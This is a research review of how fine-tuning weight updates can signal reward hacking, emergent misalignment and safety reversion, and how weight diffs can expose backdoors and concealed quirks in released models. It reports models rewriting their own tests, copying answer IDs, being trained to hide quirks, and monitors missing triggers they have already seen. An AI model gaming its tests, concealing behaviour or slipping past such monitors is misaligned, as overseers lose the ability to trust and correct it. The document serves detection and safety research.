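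Four problem orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset of reward hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders of the same problems. They used no special directions. Accuracy on honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Reordering the problems can therefore nearly double the time before hacking without identifying how hacking changes the weights.

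Repeated runs with identical settings also varied. When Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%. The delay with TDGA is larger than either effect. It is at least fourfold for the versions that stayed free of hacking until step 200. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the delay, but slower learning plausibly could.

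A fixed set of trusted directions may also be too simple a defense. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) reports that the subspaces that amplify safe behavior also amplify useful behavior, in both the weights and the activations of five Llama and Qwen models. Ponkshe et al. concluded that subspace-based defenses have fundamental limits. Their experiments concern safety, but copying an ID and solving a problem could overlap in the same way, since both end with the model writing a number.

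*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a related problem in which fine-tuning gradients can start out almost perpendicular to the directions that affect safety, but the curvature of the loss can later bend the path toward them. A constraint based on the starting model misses this change. TDGA is stricter than avoiding a few dangerous directions, because it allows updates only along trusted ones. But those directions may still become more or less useful as the model learns, and Deng and colleagues report early positive results from updating them repeatedly.

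### Stable concepts in a model that hacks

A model can start exploiting its reward even though its internal representation of a shortcut hardly changes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied two small language models that could rewrite the tests for their own programs. They extracted one direction each for taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that concept, computed the direction as the average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs, and used the other 20 to check it.

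Directions extracted again after a clean run and after a hacking run all had a cosine of at least 0.99 with those of the original model. The answers' average score along the shortcut direction rose with the hacking rate in the hacking run and stayed level in the clean run. The representation of the concept was therefore stable, but the hacking model's answers activated it more strongly.

This is consistent with the rotation that Deng and colleagues found. A direction similarity between updates compares the changes, while the 0.99 compares the representations themselves, which a short training run would hardly alter, whether clean or hacking. Suppose a concept direction starts as (1, 0), and becomes (1, 0.1) in a clean run and (1, −0.1) in a hacking run. Both new directions have a cosine of 0.995 with the original, but the changes, (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), point in opposite directions.

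A randomly chosen hacking answer scores higher on the shortcut direction than a randomly chosen non-hacking answer 97% of the time. Wu and Tang also tried directions for verbosity, formality and code style, which scored 51% to 57%, where 50% is chance. These controls make it unlikely that just any meaningful direction would have worked, a doubt that the vampire direction raises about the routing experiment.

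A direction that responds to hacking can partly measure something else. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. They computed one direction from passages in which the model decided to hack and another from passages in which it declined. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.35, far higher than it would be for unrelated directions.

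Both kinds of passage tend to come at a decision point, shortly before the model acts. Meek and colleagues suggest that the part the two directions share reflects pressure to finish the task, and they removed it by subtracting one direction from the other. For weight updates, the corresponding step would be to compare the hacking run with a run that abruptly learns something legitimate, because any rotation common to both is not a sign of hacking.

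### Rotation and drift in other kinds of misalignment

Emergent misalignment offers a test of whether a sudden turn marks a change in behavior. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied this in 2025 using a LoRA adapter with a single direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that their experiment found a sharp transition in the adapter that coincided with the change in behavior.

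The measure compares the adapter vector v at three checkpoints:

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t).

On a straight path, the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of v_t, so the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. A random walk also gives about 0, because the stretches before and after v_t share no training steps. A jump from −1 toward 0 can therefore mean either a real turn or a temporary loss of direction.

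Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Rotation spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the changes in misalignment. In later phases, rotation rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the swings grew from phase to phase. Rotation was therefore a poor indicator of behavior in these runs.

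The replication is also limited. It compares the spike in the single-direction adapter with misalignment scores from a larger adapter, although both setups behaved similarly overall, and it uses supervised fine-tuning on only one model. The behavior was also sensitive to the data. A brief phase of safe training at first seemed to keep the model from becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues equalized the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

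Harmful change can also occur without a change in direction. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. It uses the model's training history to define a direction that points back toward earlier behavior, then measures the drift of the model's activations along it. The cosine similarity between the drift and this direction was 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by step 20. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in activation space.

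Comparing against random directions is a weak test, since real activations vary mostly along a few common directions. Blocking movement along the reversion direction gave stronger evidence. It reduced the rate of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. The remaining 8.5% is consistent with the paper's caution that other directions may also matter for safety.

These measurements concern activations, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights. During fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions, the weights moved steadily along two directions associated with unsafe behavior and barely moved along a safety direction. An alarm that responds only to rotation could miss this damage, because a model can become less safe while its weights keep moving in the same direction.

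### What a usable warning signal would need

The published comparison uses step 80, but measured reward had already approached 0.9 by about step 50. To provide a warning, the measure would have to change before hacking dominates. Updates computed over short, separate stretches of training would probably show a change sooner than the cumulative update, which still includes all the earlier clean steps. They would also be noisier, so the stretches could not be too short.

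The alarm also needs a reliable reference direction. In the runs that Wu and Tang studied, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own code still failed the new tests. The models then returned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they began to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. A reference direction taken from the first ten steps would include failed hacking, so the alarm might sound when the model returned to honest work.

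False alarms matter because most runs may be clean. Suppose 10 of 200 runs learn to hack, and an alarm catches 8 of them. If it also sounds in 10% of the 190 clean runs, it produces 19 false alarms, so about 70% of all alarms are false. Such an alarm would rarely justify stopping an expensive run, but it could justify a closer look at the model's answers.

Monitoring many matrices makes false alarms more likely. If each of 252 matrices has a 1% chance of a false alarm and they vary independently, the chance of at least one is 92%. Real matrices are related, so the figure would be lower, but it is still risky to base an alarm on the least similar layer. Checking repeatedly during a run further increases the chance of a false alarm. The threshold should therefore be set for the whole monitoring procedure, including every matrix and every check.

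One clean run provides almost no evidence about the false-alarm rate. If an alarm does not go off in 60 independent clean runs, the rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 such runs without an alarm. Such a study is feasible with small models. The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 per run. The clean runs would need to include changes of curriculum, learning rate and legitimate task, since these could also rotate the leading direction.

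The signal should also outperform simpler checks. With the ID loophole, testing the model on problems without IDs shows the damage directly, and anyone with clean data for TDGA could run this test. For hacks that don't appear in the written reasoning, Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at several points and forces the model to answer. A model that copies the ID can often answer correctly after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that solves the problem usually needs most of it. The TRACE score rose when hacking began and stayed level in the clean run. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both runs.

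TRACE was less reliable early in training. When Wang, Pham and colleagues tested it before hacking became obvious in the text, its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was at most 53%. Leading directions could be useful in that period, particularly for loopholes that nobody has thought to test. To check this, researchers would have to compare all these signals on the same runs, at the same false-alarm rate, and record how many steps before the onset each one raises an alarm.

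## What do update directions show about different kinds of training?

Researchers need a series of checkpoints to follow a direction through a training run, but they can compute the finished update from just two models, one from before training and one from after. They can therefore compare updates across training methods and datasets, and search a published model for behavior that its makers did not disclose. This work uses the singular vectors of the update ΔW, which describe what training changed, and those of the pretrained matrix W_0, which describe what the layer already did. The singular vectors of W_0 are called principal directions here, and training can rotate them.

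### Six objectives, one dataset

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with six objectives on math solutions written by a stronger model. SFT trains the model to imitate every solution, RFT uses only the correct ones, and RIFT weights each solution by its reward. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. Offline GRPO scores each solution against others for the same problem, as ordinary GRPO does, but doesn't sample new ones. DPO uses pairs of better and worse solutions.

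All six runs trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 in the attention matrices, starting from the same random seed. For two rank-1 updates, the cosine is the product of the output-side and input-side cosines:

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = ⟨u, u′⟩⟨v, v′⟩.

The table compares the leading directions and the whole updates.

| Runs compared | Output direction | Input direction | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, RFT and RIFT with one another | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 |
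| These three with offline GRPO | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 | About 0.74 |
| These three with DFT | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 | About 0.55 |
| These three with DPO | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 | About 0.06 |
| SFT with SFT from another seed | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Dropping or reweighting the wrong solutions hardly changed the direction of the update. Changing the random seed changed it more than any change of objective except DPO. (The last row uses the lowest of three learning rates. At the highest, the cosine was 0.36.)

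The cause is again LoRA's starting values, a random input matrix A and an output matrix B of zeros. The first step changes only B and gives an update BA proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the gradient. This keeps the output side of G but confines the input side to the 32 dimensions that A spans. In a layer with 2,560 inputs, two seeds would turn the same input direction into two vectors with an expected cosine of 32/2,560, or about 0.01. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that every method except DPO reads from nearly the same inputs, but this agreement comes mainly from the shared random matrix. The agreement on the output side does not depend on the seed. Blending the two seeds' updates did not raise the loss, so the two runs had reached equivalent solutions.

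DPO's separate direction is harder to interpret because its learning rate was ten times lower, and for SFT a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reduce the cosine to about 0.55. DPO also had 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 solutions for the other methods. In 1,000 steps of 32 examples, DPO saw each pair about 18 times, while the other methods saw less than half of their solutions.

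The source of the answers seems to matter more than the GRPO formula. GRPO's update had a cosine of 0.025 with the SFT update when the model learned from its own new answers, and about 0.74 when it trained offline. The online run was also shorter and used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. The updates from online GRPO and the similar method DAPO had a cosine of −0.16, so these runs do not show a common reinforcement learning direction.

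None of the six objectives clearly improved accuracy on GSM8K. The model scored 94.0% before training, 93.5% to 94.2% after DPO, and about 87% to 88% after the other five methods. Nikolich and colleagues describe DPO as the most accurate method, but it may have preserved the model's accuracy only because its update was 13 times smaller than SFT's. DPO's score of 30.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 is unreliable, since a second DPO run scored 13.3%.

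### New seeds, new data and the sign of an update

Altaf compared fully fine-tuned models, which have no random LoRA matrix. For each weight matrix, he took the 16 strongest output directions of two updates and computed

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / 16,

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. He also computed the cosine of the whole updates.

| Runs compared | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
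|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Code, longer run with 97% of the same data | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.003–0.006 | 0.003–0.004 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – |

Fine-tuning runs on unrelated data share output directions four to six times more than they would by chance, but the cosine similarities between their updates are almost zero. Fine-tuning evidently uses some output directions regardless of the data, and connects them to different inputs or uses them with different signs. So an overlap above chance is not evidence that two models learned the same thing.

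Two runs with the same objective had cosines of 0.08 to 0.42 in Altaf's experiment, while runs with different objectives reached 0.97 in the previous one. This is mainly because Nikolich and colleagues kept the seed and the solutions and changed the objective, whereas Altaf kept the objective and changed the seed and the data sample. When he reused nearly all the data for code, the Qwen cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.45. LoRA also removes most of the long tail of weak directions. This tail holds most of the energy in a full update, and there is little reason to expect it to match between separate runs. Altaf's runs were also small, at about five million tokens each, so less of the noise averaged out.

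The cosine also has a sign, which matters for preference training. Swapping the better and worse answers in a pair reverses that pair's effect on the weights, but an update and its negative have the same singular subspaces. The subspace overlap was 0.28 between two real DPO runs and 0.27 between a real run and the control with half of its pairs swapped. The cosine distinguished the control more clearly, since it was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the control.

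Altaf does not attribute this difference solely to the learned preference, because the two real runs shared 16% of their pairs. If every pair moved the weights in its own random direction, the shared pairs alone would give a cosine of 0.16. The control shared as many pairs with the second run, but half of them moved the weights the opposite way, so their effects would cancel. Shared data could therefore produce the same pattern without a common preference. Two runs on separate sets of pairs would show whether the difference remains without shared data.

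A low cosine between the weight changes from two training methods is weak evidence that the methods work differently, because unrelated changes to a large matrix are almost perpendicular. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 chains of fine-tuning stages and found that the changes from reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to those from the preceding SFT. It did not find a geometric difference that cleanly separates SFT from reinforcement learning across the chains.

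### Do updates avoid the principal directions?

An update can be written in terms of the pretrained matrix's own singular vectors:

P = U_0ᵀ ΔW V_0.

The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly the update connects the old input direction j to the old output direction i. To a first approximation, the diagonal entries change the singular values of W_0 and the off-diagonal entries rotate its singular vectors. If W_0 is not square, part of the update can lie outside these directions.

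For example, let W_0 have rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), so that its leading output direction is (1, 0). An update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) raises the largest singular value from 10 to 11 without turning any singular direction. An update with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) barely changes the largest singular value, but turns the leading output direction of the weights by almost 6 degrees. This second update's own leading output direction is (0, 1), so an update can turn the leading direction of the weights even when its own is perpendicular to it.

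Zhu and colleagues report that RLVR avoids the principal directions of the weights, while SFT rotates them. They measured the angles between the leading subspaces before and after training. The angles were small under RLVR and larger under SFT, even for two 14-billion-parameter models with matching math performance. But smaller updates rotate these subspaces less, whatever the training method, and Cai and colleagues measured an SFT update about a thousand times larger than one from DAPO. A fair comparison would require scaling the updates to the same size.

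A second test concerns individual weights. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt W_0 from its leading singular directions and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. The weights that RLVR had visibly changed included fewer principal weights, and more of the smallest weights, than chance would predict. Rounding could produce both results, because principal weights tend to be large and bf16 hides larger changes in large weights than in small ones. The test should therefore compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or use 32-bit checkpoints.

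Rounding also complicates their test of cause and effect. They rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained the model again. The overlap between the weights that changed this time and those that changed originally fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. They conclude that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. However, a rotation also changes which weights are large, and so which changes survive rounding.

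Choosing before training which weights can change gives better evidence. When only the principal half could change, the model moved away from its starting behavior most slowly and learned least well, though rounding may also have slowed this run if the model computed its answers in bf16. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, gave nearly the same result as training all the weights, so RLVR does not need to change the large principal weights.

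In the unfinished draft *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about rotation. Their curves of the angles before and after training are almost identical for SFT and reinforcement learning. They interpret the first angles, about 25 to 30 degrees, as those of the leading singular vectors. But the method they describe returns angles between whole subspaces, sorted from smallest to largest, so the curve must rise and its first value need not belong to the leading vector.

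### Rotation and forgetting

Jin and colleagues also connect rotation to forgetting. They trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. The singular values of the weights hardly changed. Restoring the earlier singular vectors for the largest 20% of singular values recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the new rule.

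Experiments by Qi and colleagues seem to confirm that singular values matter little. They removed the diagonal part of P from finished updates and tested the models on five sets of math problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. However, some of the gains were small, since a case counted if training had improved the score by just one point.

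Both findings are less surprising given how few of P's entries lie on the diagonal. If P is 1,000 by 1,000, only 1,000 of its million entries are diagonal, so a random update has 0.1% of its energy there. Almost any small update therefore consists mainly of rotation, and undoing that rotation reverses most of the training. A fair test would also remove the same amount of energy from elsewhere in the update and compare the effects.

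The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without the diagonal part, its score fell by 20.3 points, it used "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, and it often kept changing its approach without giving a final answer. Changes in singular values can evidently matter a great deal when training is aggressive enough.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to limit forgetting by adding a penalty to the SFT loss:

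λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W_0)V_k‖²,

where U_k and V_k hold the k leading singular vectors of W_0, with k = 768 by default. The idea is that these directions coincide with those in which the loss curves sharply, so moving along them damages existing skills. In the first attention layer, the most dominant 5% of the entries of P held about 20% of the gradient's energy.

The method's name is slightly misleading. With k = 1 in the two-by-two example, the penalty applies to the update that stretches the leading direction but not to the one that turns it. With k = 768, the penalty limits mixing among the leading directions but still allows them to turn toward the unprotected ones.

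The penalty had modest benefits. Ordinary SFT on math lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on six tests of other abilities from 54.1 to 52.7, and the penalty raised it to 53.4. It also raised the math average from 37.8 to 39.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT improved the other abilities, and the penalty made almost no difference.

In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the principal directions stay stable because new tasks can reuse them. In vision and language models, the leading singular vectors of the weights changed little during fine-tuning, mainly because the updates were small compared with the weights. Some large updates also left these vectors in place, because the updates' own leading directions lined up with those of the pretrained weights.

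Exchanging the top 30 singular vectors between BERT language models fine-tuned for different tasks also caused little loss of accuracy, while replacing them with random vectors caused clear damage. The damage shows that the models need these vectors, but the exchange was bound to be harmless because fine-tuning had hardly moved them. A stronger result is that a model can train only the leading block of P, about 0.2% of the parameters, and remain competitive on a standard set of language tasks. The off-diagonal entries in this block can still rotate the singular vectors within the leading subspace, so this method can change their directions as well as their strengths.

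The rotation penalty protects this same kind of block. The two results are compatible if small changes to the block have large effects, since changing it would then be an efficient way to learn a new task but could damage existing skills.

### Searching finished models for hidden behavior

Companies often publish a model's weights without its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the update to look for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Their method works as follows:

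1. Subtract the base model from the fine-tuned one and compute the SVD of each update to the attention and MLP output matrices.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, or 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

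The monitor's false-alarm rate falls as it processes more inputs. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the nth one sets a new high or low along a given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were below 1% for every backdoored model.

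| Fine-tuned models | Prompts flagged | Completed answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Unlearning of a topic, three models | 34–89% | 36–95% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 27% to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. Their monitor did much better with other words. More generally, the monitor can't detect a trigger that its range already includes. For the same reason, it may miss a trigger that it has already flagged once.

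Directions from the update were more reliable than directions from the weights. Detection with the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights ranged from perfect to nearly random.

Auditing a model before release is harder than monitoring it in use, because the auditor must already have text that brings out the behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models and had a language model describe what activated each direction most. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions did not predict the ranking of those two. No direction in OLMo concerned politics, although political content made up 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data, so the absence of a direction does not prove that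 the data lacked a topic.

An informal study posted online used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with quirks that further training had taught them not to admit. The researchers kept only the leading direction of each LoRA update, asked the resulting model about its unusual habits, and had another model make ten guesses at the quirk from the answers. One of the guesses was right in 85% to 98% of attempts for models that had learned their quirk from documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, which is close to the benchmark's baseline.

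The researchers suggest that the leading direction holds the quirk and weaker ones hold the training to conceal it, but they did not test this. The two groups already differed before the concealment training, when the document-trained models admitted their quirk 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. Removing directions also weakens the whole update, which might undo the concealment by itself, so a useful control would shrink every direction equally. In Altaf's experiment on math problems, shrinking every direction equally raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with less than one point for shrinking only the weaker directions.

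The method also failed on a model trained to exploit 52 different biases of a reward model. The leading direction revealed none of them, and the top two or three directions revealed three of the biases.

Other auditors translate directions into words by calculating which tokens each one makes more likely. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an earlier detector of this kind found the backdoor's output mainly when a large share of the training data contained the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, improved the translation by estimating how later layers transform each direction. Their best method ranked a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Computing this score requires knowing the word in advance, so it measures how useful the ranked lists are but can't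 detect a backdoor by itself. Every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or evasion attempt.

Every backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had therefore identified a phrase that the model learned to recognize, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor.
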